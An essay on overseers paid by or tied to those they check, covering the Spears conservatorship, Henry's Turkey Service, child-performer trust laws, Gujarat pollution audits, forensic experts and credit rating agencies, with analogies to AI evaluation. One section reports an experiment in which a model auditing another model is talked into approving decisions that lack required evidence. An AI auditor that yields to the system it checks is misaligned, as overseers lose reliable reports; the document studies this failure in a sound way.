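Fans began demanding her release in 2019, after she cancelled the residency and entered a mental health facility. Many people dismissed them as conspiracy theorists. In 2020, she opposed her father's attempt to seal a court filing and welcomed public scrutiny, as Courthouse News reports in *Britney Spears Shows Love for #FreeBritney in Court Filing*. She also refused to perform while he remained in charge. An elderly ward with dementia has no such leverage, because her guardian's fee does not depend on her cooperation.

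The arrangement ended within five months of Spears's June 2021 speech. Dalton (2021), in *Judge dissolves Britney Spears' conservatorship*, reports that Judge Brenda Penny, who had taken over the case, let Spears choose her own lawyer in July, suspended her father in September and ended the conservatorship on 12 November. Penny did not order a new psychiatric evaluation.

The most serious allegations came out only near the end. A former employee of the security company said that Britney Spears's father had the company copy her messages, including those with her lawyer, and hide a recorder in her bedroom. According to Rosengart's 2022 filing, he also said that guards who sympathised with her lost their places on her security team. Deccan Herald's *Britney Spears fights father's fee claim, alleges financial misconduct* reports that the company received almost $6 million from her estate. Her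 father's lawyers called Rosengart's allegations anything from unsubstantiated to impossible, and the security company said it had acted legally. No court decided whether the allegations were true, because father and daughter reached a confidential settlement in 2024, according to NBC Miami's *Britney and Jamie Spears settle legal dispute over conservatorship*.

### Henry's Turkey Service

The men employed by Henry's Turkey Service, a Texas company, did not have Spears's wealth and fame, or millions of people who could see them working. In the 1960s, the company began hiring men with intellectual disabilities who had left Texas institutions. Over about 40 years it sent hundreds of them to Iowa, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Payout Reduced in Henry's Turkey Discrimination Case* (2013). They worked at a turkey processing plant and lived in a century-old schoolhouse that Henry's had turned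 into a bunkhouse. The company oversaw their care, work and lodging, according to Newsday's *Iowa jury awards 32 disabled men $240M for years of abuse*.

Each man was left with $65 a month after the company deducted room and board. They worked at least 35 hours a week, according to the Center for Public Integrity, so they kept about 43 cents an hour. Wisniewski reported for Reuters that other workers earned $11 to $12 an hour for the same job. At $11 an hour, each man would have earned about $1,670 a month. To leave him with $65, Henry's would have had to charge him about $1,600 a month for room and board in a building with rodents, a leaking roof and too little heating.

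The plant's owner, West Liberty Foods, paid Henry's rather than the men. WATTAgNet's *Disabled turkey plant workers awarded $240 million* reports that it was paying more than $500,000 a year by 2008 and that nobody accused West Liberty Foods of wrongdoing. Even if all 32 men in the later lawsuit were working that year, their combined pay came to less than $25,000. Henry's had other costs, such as food and supervisors, but it kept whatever it did not spend on the men. A supervisor with a 1.5% share gains when the ward works more, but Henry's also gained whenever it spent less on a man's food, heating or medical care.

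The abuse became public only in 2009. The state fire marshal closed the bunkhouse as unsafe, and Henry's shut down that February. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, then sued on the men's behalf. In 2012 a judge awarded them $1.3 million for the pay discrimination.

On 1 May 2013, a jury awarded each of the 32 men $7.5 million for the abuse, $240 million in all. It found that they had suffered harassment, harsh discipline, denial of medical care and limits on their freedom, and that their disabilities had made them vulnerable to this treatment, according to EEOC's *Henry's Turkey Service Heirs Must Turn Over Almost $600,000 Owed Disabled Workers*. But federal law caps such damages at $50,000 a person when an employer has fewer than 101 workers. The judge therefore had to cut the award to $1.6 million, according to Insurance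 Journal's *Cap Forces Judge to Slash Landmark $240M EEOC Verdict to $1.6M* (2013).

Together, the two awards came to $2.9 million, less than the plant would have paid Henry's in six years at the 2008 rate. A company that expected to be caught after 40 years, if at all, could have treated that as a business expense. The men also had trouble collecting the money, and the EEOC was still pursuing the company's heirs years after the verdict.

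### Jackie Coogan and the 15% rule

Parents who manage a child's career have a similar conflict, and American states have tried to limit it by law. Jackie Coogan became a film star as a small boy in the 1920s. At 21 he discovered that his mother and stepfather had spent most of his earnings and had to sue them for what was left, according to Children in Film's *Rules & Laws*. California passed the first "Coogan Law" in 1939.

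The law now makes a child's earnings the child's own property and requires the employer to put 15% of gross pay into a blocked trust account within 15 business days. Neither the child nor the parents can withdraw the money before the child turns 18 unless a judge agrees. Nixon Peabody's *How Coogan's Law and the Child Content Creator Rights Act affect young creators* (2024) lists New York, Illinois, Louisiana and New Mexico as other states that require such accounts.

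Suppose a child signs a $100,000 film contract, with 10% going to an agent, 15% to a parent acting as manager and 20% to taxes. The studio pays $15,000 into the trust, and the fees and taxes take another $45,000. The remaining $40,000 legally belongs to the child, but the 15% rule does not stop the parents from spending it. The parent's commission equals the whole trust deposit, and a second contract of the same size would bring the parent another $15,000. The law guarantees that the child will have some money at 18, but it barely reduces the parent's incentive to find more work.

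### Children in their parents' videos

The old law did not cover families who earn money from online videos because they had no studio to make the deposit. In 2023, Illinois became the first state to require parents to set money aside from such videos. Its law applies when a child appears in at least 30% of a parent's paid content over 30 days, according to Good Morning America's *California becomes latest state to require parents to save earnings*. Other states tie the deposit to the child's time on screen. *The Dark Reality of Family Vlogging* (2025) describes a rule that gives a child who appears in 40% of a month's content 40% of the profits. The California formula in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code* (2025) multiplies the child's share of the minutes by the income from videos featuring the child, and then by 0.65.

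The table applies these rules to $100,000 of income, with no distinction between income and profit. For the videos, it assumes a child who appears in 40% of the minutes.

| Rule | Amount set aside | Who must set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of a film contract | $15,000 | The studio |
| Share equal to time on screen | $40,000 | The parent |
| California's formula for family videos | $26,000 | The parent |

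The newer rules nominally protect more money, but they are easier to break. A studio gains nothing by withholding the deposit, whereas a parent who makes family videos keeps whatever she fails to deposit. The parent also records how many minutes the child appeared, and under a threshold like the one in Illinois, she owes nothing if she reports 29% instead of 30%. Edwards, an entertainment lawyer quoted in ABA Journal, points out that these laws generally make parents, rather than the brands that pay them, responsible for the accounts.

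Illinois lets children sue parents who set nothing aside, as Route Fifty's *New 'kidfluencer' law allows child social media stars to sue parents* (2023) explains. A child who depends on her parents is unlikely to sue them before she leaves home, and by then the money may be gone. Coogan won his case against his family too late to recover most of his fortune.

Evidence that parents comply is hard to find. MultiState, which tracks legislation, counted 16 states that had introduced bills requiring trust accounts, but that count doesn't measure how many parents have opened an account or deposited the right amount. The Illinois law took effect only in July 2024, so many of the children it covers will not be adults for years. A state could learn more by comparing a sample of parents' deposits with payment records from the video platforms.

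### Hours, consent and the choice to stop

A trust account does not limit how long a child works. California has separate rules for child performers' working hours, schooling and work permits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Inspectors can visit a film set more easily than a family's kitchen, where a parent may be filming at breakfast.

The money also doesn't show that the child agreed to appear. Tech Policy Press' *The Coming Wave of Child Influencer Regulation* asks whether children feel pressured to post when their parents are the producers. A seven-year-old who smiles for the camera may be enjoying herself or trying to please her mother, who has a financial reason to assume her daughter is enjoying herself.

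Utah's law covers more than money, and also gives people a way to have videos of their childhood deleted. Good Morning America's *Utah joins California, Illinois in establishing safeguards for child influencers* (2025) reports that the law's supporters included Kevin Franke, whose ex-wife Ruby became famous for YouTube videos of their six children and later pleaded guilty to child abuse. People can have an embarrassing video removed years later, but the right to deletion doesn't let them refuse to make videos while they are children.

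### Control of work, money and information

In both the Spears and Henry's cases, one party assigned the work, held the money and shaped what outsiders learned. Parents who film their children are in much the same position. Each kind of control makes the others harder to challenge. Spears could not spend her own money freely, so she could not simply hire a lawyer to contest her schedule. The men in Iowa depended on their employer for housing, which they could have put at risk by complaining about wages. A child's cheerful videos are evidence that she is happy, but her parents choose which clips to publish.

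The work itself can also make outsiders less suspicious. Britney Spears's concerts made her conservatorship look successful, and a turkey plant whose workers arrived on time had little commercial reason to ask about conditions in the bunkhouse. An AI agent that keeps completing profitable tasks could reassure people in the same way. The company running it typically sets its tasks, collects the revenue and keeps the logs. A few writers have proposed setting aside some of that revenue for the agent, but the company would still control the tasks and the logs.

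Something different ended the control in each case. Spears had fans, reporters and eventually a lawyer she chose herself. In Iowa, a state official had the power to close the building. Coogan grew up, asked for his money and could sue. None of them was rescued by a supervisor who took a share of the earnings. But these are only the cases that people discovered. If a well-paid manager spoke up early in another case, it might have ended without a lawsuit or a news story.

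## Experiments that changed who pays the overseer

The court never tried paying James Spears a fixed salary, so nobody can know how he would have managed his daughter's career on one. Experimenters can randomly assign different terms to similar overseers and compare what they report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the most useful trial of this kind, a two-year experiment at factories in western India that changed how pollution auditors got work and were paid.

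### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in its air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Before the reform, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

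The regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the system worked badly. One likely reason was that plants paid too little for a proper audit. They paid about $480 on average, and some auditors would supply a report for $200 to $300, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often didn't take all the readings they reported.

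The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them on new terms for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use her.
- They paid her a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of her readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
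- In the second year, her fee depended on how closely her readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

A team could audit at most 15 plants a year. At that limit, a team in the most accurate half would earn $5,250 a year more than one in the least accurate quarter.

### How much more truthfully the auditors reported

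Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that were audited on the old terms, without warning their auditors. For particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were over it.

The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. The table shows the share of particulate readings that were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

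| Terms | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New terms | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the back-checks did not, which suggests that plants were not cleaning up just enough to pass. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Auditors even reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, presumably because writing down a safe number was cheaper than measuring.

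Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old terms falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new terms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to about 6%. In the table, auditors on the new terms still reported far more readings just below the limit than the back-checkers found, which suggests that they continued to invent some.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned it to a plant than when the plant had hired it. Better auditors volunteering for the new terms therefore does not explain the result. The comparison also rules out higher fees making auditors comfortable enough to be honest, because a firm could have spent the extra income on better work for all its clients. When Duflo and colleagues compared these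 firms' readings directly with the back-checks, the new terms again appeared to improve accuracy, but there were fewer data and the difference could have been due to chance.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new terms. For one common measure of organic waste in water, which has a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre.

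The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was small enough to be chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, describes a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which could suggest to readers that the trial had shown cleaner air. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants audited on the old terms. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had reason to leave those readings uncapped, since other samples from the same plants were also very high.

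The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit. It did so in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit. Truthful reports on an AI system would probably have a similarly limited effect on its developer if no one were willing to act on them.

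Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but called these numbers "far from definitive". They also warned that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### The package and its parts

The 80% fall in false reports can only be attributed to the package as a whole, because every plant on the new terms got the same combination and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The timing still allows some narrower conclusions.

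Auditors on the new terms reported more pollution from the start of the first year, before anyone offered them a bonus for accuracy. Random assignment, the pooled fee and back-checks were therefore together enough to change what they reported. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend. The bonus probably caused much of that jump, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once and also used the first year's readings to show each auditor how they would score her accuracy. Seeing those scores might have made some auditors more careful even without the money.

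The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors working under the old terms reported more accurately after a surprise back-check on one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

No comparable evidence isolates the pooled fee or the random assignment, so the trial does not show that changing who pays the overseer is enough. Duflo and colleagues doubted that any part of the package would do much alone. A plant that cannot choose its auditor can still bribe her, and an auditor who is paid more but not back-checked can keep the money and invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, back-checks have to outweigh the business that an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. In Tirole's terms, the package raised the bribe needed to keep an auditor silent.

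In the trial, a second team could also measure the same chimney and show that the first reading was wrong, an advantage that many AI overseers lack. Rerunning a test on a stored version of an AI model may be easier than returning to a factory, so back-checks could work well for test results. They would be less useful for checking the judgement that a system is safe enough to release, because two honest evaluators can read the same results and disagree about that. In such cases, paying a bonus for agreement could teach evaluators to guess what the back-checker will conclude.

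### What Indian regulators kept

The Gujarat regulator approved the reform in 2012, but a court had created the audit system, so a court also had to approve the change. This delayed the reform until January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the trial (*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and software picks the auditor at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose a friendly one.

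The regulator did not introduce on-site back-checks. As of 2019, its officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves, and a former official told 3ie that it had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". No official explained why back-checks were left out, but 3ie suggested that the cause might be a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat left out a part for which there is some separate evidence, while keeping the parts whose separate effects are unknown. The 80% figure is weak evidence of how well this reduced version works.

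Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the reform but made no changes. Neither state had an audit system to build on, and both continued to let plants certify their own compliance. Gujarat also had a senior official, Hardik Shah, who had worked on the trial and promoted its findings through several changes of leadership.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change went further in 2025 by issuing national rules for environmental auditors. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules forbid auditors to have financial or other ties to the companies they audit, but leave their fees to later guidelines. According to an extract on TaxTMI, a legal information site, the rules also require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. Mongabay India, however, describes companies hiring auditors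 to check their own compliance, so some client-paid auditing may continue. On 30 December 2025, the ministry was still only listing the eligible bidders to run the agency that will certify and monitor the auditors. Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle than pay, since 5,671 of the state pollution boards' 11,562 posts were vacant.

### Experts who believed a side had hired them

The Gujarat auditors had commercial reasons to please a client. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether an overseer's judgement shifts when both sides pay the same amount (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*).

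American prosecutors and defence lawyers often hire psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is, and the two sides' experts often disagree. This may be because lawyers pick experts who already lean their way. To rule that out, Murrie and colleagues offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two scoring tools if they returned a few weeks later to score case files at $100 each. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the 108 who returned heard a lawyer speak for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same three files from real past cases, and some scored a fourth.

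The PCL-R, a psychopathy measure, relies partly on the scorer's impressions, such as whether the offender is superficially charming. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored each of the three main offenders about 3 points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. Scores of 30 or more usually signal danger, so a shift of a few points can matter. Pacific Standard also reports that when the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than 6 points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

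The bias was smaller with the other tool, the Static-99R, which leaves less to judgement. In 18 to 20% of pairs, the prosecution's score was higher by more than two standard errors, a measure of the tool's normal imprecision. RSOL Wisconsin's blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) adds that the average difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files. The largest effect Murrie and colleagues found with either tool was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

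This difference between the tools suggests that a detailed scoring guide could be a safeguard that doesn't involve pay, because it gives an overseer less room to favour whoever hired her. But a guide also limits what she looks for, and it would not have stopped the Gujarat auditors, who invented the numbers they reported on a standard form.

The experiment measured the gap between two hired groups, not their distance from a neutral score, so it doesn't show which experts were wrong. It also doesn't separate the effect of loyalty to a side from the effects of the lawyer's short talk or the hope of more work. Still, one brief meeting was enough to produce a gap. An evaluator who has worked with the same AI company for years and likes the people there may feel a stronger pull. Paying her from a central fund would leave that attachment in place unless someone also rotated her to other companies.

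### Can an overseer be honest and still biased?

The hired experts did not seem to think of themselves as dishonest. When Murrie and colleagues later sent them their scores, the experts tended to say that other kinds of expert were the vulnerable ones. For example, those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

People may make biased public statements to protect their reputations, without believing them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this by comparing the public statements of people affiliated with an interested party with the same people's private judgements, for which they had clear incentives to be objective. If participants were only shading the truth for their side, their private judgements should have been unbiased. Those judgements were still biased, and they were consistent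 with the public statements. Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

The penalties in the economic models deter an overseer who knows that she is approving something dangerous. If she sincerely thinks the system is safe, she will not expect to be penalized, and a larger penalty will change her decision much less. She may also pass an investigation that looks for signs of lying.

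The Gujarat auditors' bias was probably deliberate, since no one sincerely believes in a reading she never took, and many auditors quickly changed their reports once accuracy paid better. Incentives may therefore work best where the bias involves skipping or falsifying measurable work, such as running a required set of safety tests. Where the overseer has to interpret ambiguous results, preventing the conflict of interest is probably a better safeguard. Real overseers can show both deliberate and sincere bias. For example, one who privately doubts that a test matters will find it easier to skip.

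### Disclosing the conflict

The most common remedy is to let the overseer keep the conflict of interest but require her to disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure is cheap, and it seems fair to let the person receiving the advice decide how much to trust it.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. People who learned of an adviser's conflict generally did not discount her advice as much as they should have, and disclosure could make the advice itself more biased. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) traced the increased bias to two mechanisms. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects people to discount her advice exaggerates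 more to make up for it. The other is moral licensing, in which she feels freer to push her own interest because she has given fair warning.

A hypothetical example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of a serious fault. An evaluator with undisclosed shares in the developer puts the chance at 8%, and a reader believes her. If she has to disclose the shares, she says 4%. The reader, now suspicious, adds 2 points and settles on 6%. He knows about her shares, but his estimate is further from the truth than the 8% he would have believed without disclosure. Disclosure would have improved his estimate only if he had added more than 4 points, and he couldn't tell from the disclosure how many to add.

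Other experiments have found that people can trust an adviser less after she discloses a conflict of interest, yet feel more pressure to follow her advice. Refusing may feel like accusing her of dishonesty to her face. That pressure is probably weaker for a member of the public reading a report than for a patient in a surgeon's office.

Later laboratory results are mixed. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harmful effects. Each could give the adviser a reason to give less biased advice. With feedback, for instance, a client who later learns the right answer can see how far off the adviser was and stop listening to her.

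Cain and Banker doubt that the more favourable results carry over to ordinary life. They think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor has a financial interest in an operation sees a professional who seems to believe what she recommends, and may well believe it, so he has little idea how much to discount her advice. Their criticism fits Moore and colleagues' finding that biased people can be sincere.

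In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins. The advisers had a motive to exaggerate the value of one jar, but they also had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, because clients can leave an adviser who misled them.

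In the coin-jar experiment, the client was the person who needed the truth. An AI evaluator's client is usually the developer, which may prefer a lenient report, while the people who need the truth cannot switch to another evaluator. Competition for clients could then reward leniency rather than honesty, as it seems to have done among auditors in Gujarat.

Disclosure looks more useful when it goes to someone who can refuse the arrangement, as Judge Knobel could refuse the guardian Yvonne Murphy's payments to her own company. Brundage and colleagues propose that most members of an AI audit team could keep their shares in the developer if they disclosed them. This would be safer if the disclosure went to a body that could remove a member from the audit. If it were instead printed at the back of a report, readers would have to correct for the conflict themselves, and people in these experiments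 made that kind of correction badly.

### Language models as auditors

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check the work of another. The checker has no salary or shares to create a conflict of interest, but it might lose its independence in another way, by listening to the system it audits. Rohit Krishnan tested this possibility in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Strange Loop Canon.

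Krishnan ran 150 cases in which one model, the actor, defended a decision and another audited it. The decisions concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what to disclose in a model card, the document that describes an AI model's performance and limits. He built each case so that the actor had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. In one, a model had passed its overall launch threshold but performed poorly for small-business customers, and the policy required the company to disclose or fix such weaknesses.

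The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor could then reply before the auditor gave a final verdict. Krishnan counted a failure when the auditor objected at first, the actor supplied no new evidence acceptable under the policy, and the auditor still approved the decision, with or without caveats.

The auditor wrongly approved a decision in 12% of cases. It often identified the missing evidence, then accepted the actor's suggestion that disclosure or later testing could deal with it. When Krishnan reminded the auditor not to accept confidence, urgency or a polished explanation in place of evidence, the rate fell to 4%. The remaining failures all involved model cards, and they were more common when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and so knew which objection to answer. In the 25 cases where the actor could not reply, the auditor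 never wrongly approved a decision.

These numbers are small. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases in a row without a failure would occur about 4% of the time. If Krishnan had split the other 125 cases evenly between auditors with and without the reminder, the rates of 12% and 4% would mean seven or eight failures against two or three. He also built every case to be borderline, so the rates do not predict how often an AI auditor would fail on ordinary work.

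The simulation does not test pay. Krishnan compares it with the Gujarat experiment and argues that an auditor's independence depends on the system around it, including what information it receives and who may reply. His results support a narrower claim, that a reply can influence a model's verdict. They show little about institutions, because the auditor had no contract to lose, no developer chose it over a stricter rival, and no regulator checked its verdicts. In a real company, the people who choose the auditing model may have bonuses or shares, and they could replace a model that objected too often.

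Krishnan suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only if the actor supplies evidence that answers it or the auditor explains why the requirement no longer applies. He admits this is very strict, since people often change their minds for good reasons when someone explains the same facts better. But a company could check fairly easily whether auditors followed the rule by comparing the first and final verdicts in the logs.

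An experiment closer to Murrie's would give copies of one model the same file and tell each copy, at random, that the developer, a rival or a public fund had commissioned the audit. Researchers could run it thousands of times at little cost. A gap between the verdicts would show that the model had learned, perhaps from human writing, to favour whoever commissions the work. It would not show how the model responds to money, because telling a model it will be paid does not give it an income to lose.

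## Studies of auditors, raters and inspectors paid by those they check

Gujarat's regulator let researchers assign auditors at random, but regulators seldom do. For other kinds of checker, the best evidence comes from industries that changed who paid, or from comparing checkers under different commercial pressure. These studies are easier to dispute than an experiment, because something else may have changed at the same time, but they cover more industries and longer periods.

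### When S&P started charging the companies it rated

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two dominant agencies, once earned their money from investors who subscribed to their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974. Photocopying was cheap by then, so subscribers could easily share ratings with people who had not paid.

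For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers while S&P charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category, and the difference disappeared. The average rise lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year, or about $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

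Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, so a stronger economy or safer borrowers would not explain why S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, a pattern that a conflict of interest would produce.

However, a higher rating may still be accurate. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them. S&P may therefore have learned more about companies once it began charging them. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and supports this explanation. Agencies that charged issuers came to predict default more accurately and sooner than agencies that charged investors, and their more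 optimistic ratings predicted higher profits.

Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency can learn more from its clients and still give the best-paying ones the benefit of the doubt. But the default results make it hard to treat the whole 20% as error. An AI evaluator hired by a developer may likewise see parts of a model that an outsider would not, so banning client payment could leave evaluators with less information.

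### Whether competition improved ratings

Many policymakers assumed that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew unevenly. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry. If competition helped, S&P's and Moody's ratings should have become more accurate where Fitch grew most.

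Becker and Milbourn found that credit ratings became more generous as Fitch gained market share. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. The figure fell to about one in nine when they compared each company with itself over time, and it was one in 17 for individual bonds.

The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with investment-grade ratings to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

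Several other explanations fit the data badly. A boom is an unlikely cause, because Fitch did not grow faster in industries where profits or borrowing were rising. Defaults were no harder to predict where Fitch was strong, since accounting ratios predicted them just as well there. Companies also could not avoid the stricter agencies, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly every corporate bond sold to the US public, whether or not the issuer pays.

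Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. An honest agency gives up some income now because its reputation will bring in business later, and a new rival makes that later business less valuable. In the earlier example based on Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency gained from lying whenever its fee exceeded 18% of the value of the reputation it stood to lose. For an agency whose reputation is worth $10 million, that threshold is $1.8 million, and it falls to $900,000 if a competitor halves the reputation's value.

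Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They used the same measure of competition but found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved features of each industry. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to account for such features, by predicting Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence that charging issuers raises them.

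Competition may have a different effect when the customer wants accuracy. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found positive effects among stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their recommendations. Analysts also find out sooner than credit raters whether they were right.

### When reputation fails to restrain a rating agency

In June 2007, shortly before the collapse of highly rated mortgage securities, S&P was still telling a bank analyst that "reputation is more important than revenues". Covitz and Harrison (2004) had found some evidence for this claim in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, which examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. If an agency protected its clients by delaying downgrades, bond prices would fall long before the announcement. Covitz and Harrison tested predictions of this kind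 and found that agencies acted mainly to protect their reputations. But their data ended in 2002, when Fitch was still gaining ground in many industries.

Reputation restrains a rating agency only if someone discovers its mistakes in time. Many corporate bonds mature ten or twenty years after their first rating, and the analyst who rated them too generously may have retired by then. Future business must also be worth more to the agency than present business. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, during a boom in structured products, which are securities built from pools of mortgages or other loans. An agency that expects such a boom to end may earn more by approving deals now than by protecting its reputation.

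Issuers of structured products also had more power over the agencies than ordinary companies did. An agency could not rate these products from public records, so issuers could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information. In *Structured debt ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) found that issuers who brought an agency more business received better ratings from it, especially for complicated deals and during the boom.

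Investors who took these ratings at face value could lose heavily. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes simulations of a bank that held structured bonds but estimated their risk from corporate bonds with similar ratings. The bank's losses averaged 99% of its capital. Honest mistakes about unfamiliar products probably explain some of the gap between the estimated and actual risk.

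An agency that has lost its reputation may become more lenient. After a procedural mistake shut S&P out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities, the agency eased its standards compared with other agencies and recovered some of the business.

Owners can also influence a rating agency. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated companies in which those two had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The gap was wider when the investment was larger or had been held longer, and Moody's ratings were not more informative than S&P's. Paying an AI evaluator from a neutral fund would not remove this bias if the evaluator's owners also held shares in the developer.

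### Investors who want a high rating

Charging investors again would help only if they wanted accurate ratings. US life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and their regulators use credit ratings to judge the risk. An insurer can therefore earn more by holding a risky bond with a high rating. By 2025, life insurers held $478 billion of bonds with private letter ratings, which the agency shows only to whoever pays for them. That was about ten times as much as before a reform of the capital rules.

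That reform, proposed in 2017 and in force from 2021, raised capital requirements more for some insurers than for others. In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) found that the insurers facing larger increases used private ratings more. They reasoned that both groups would have turned to private ratings equally if insurers only wanted to keep information private. Privately rated bonds also defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, a difference equivalent to about one notch on the rating scale, or three among investment-grade bonds.

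Part of the extra interest on these bonds compensates investors because the bonds are hard to sell, so a study that relied on interest rates alone would overstate how inflated the ratings are. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found inflated ratings even when they compared bonds from the same issuer. That makes it unlikely that insurers had simply bought bonds from weaker companies.

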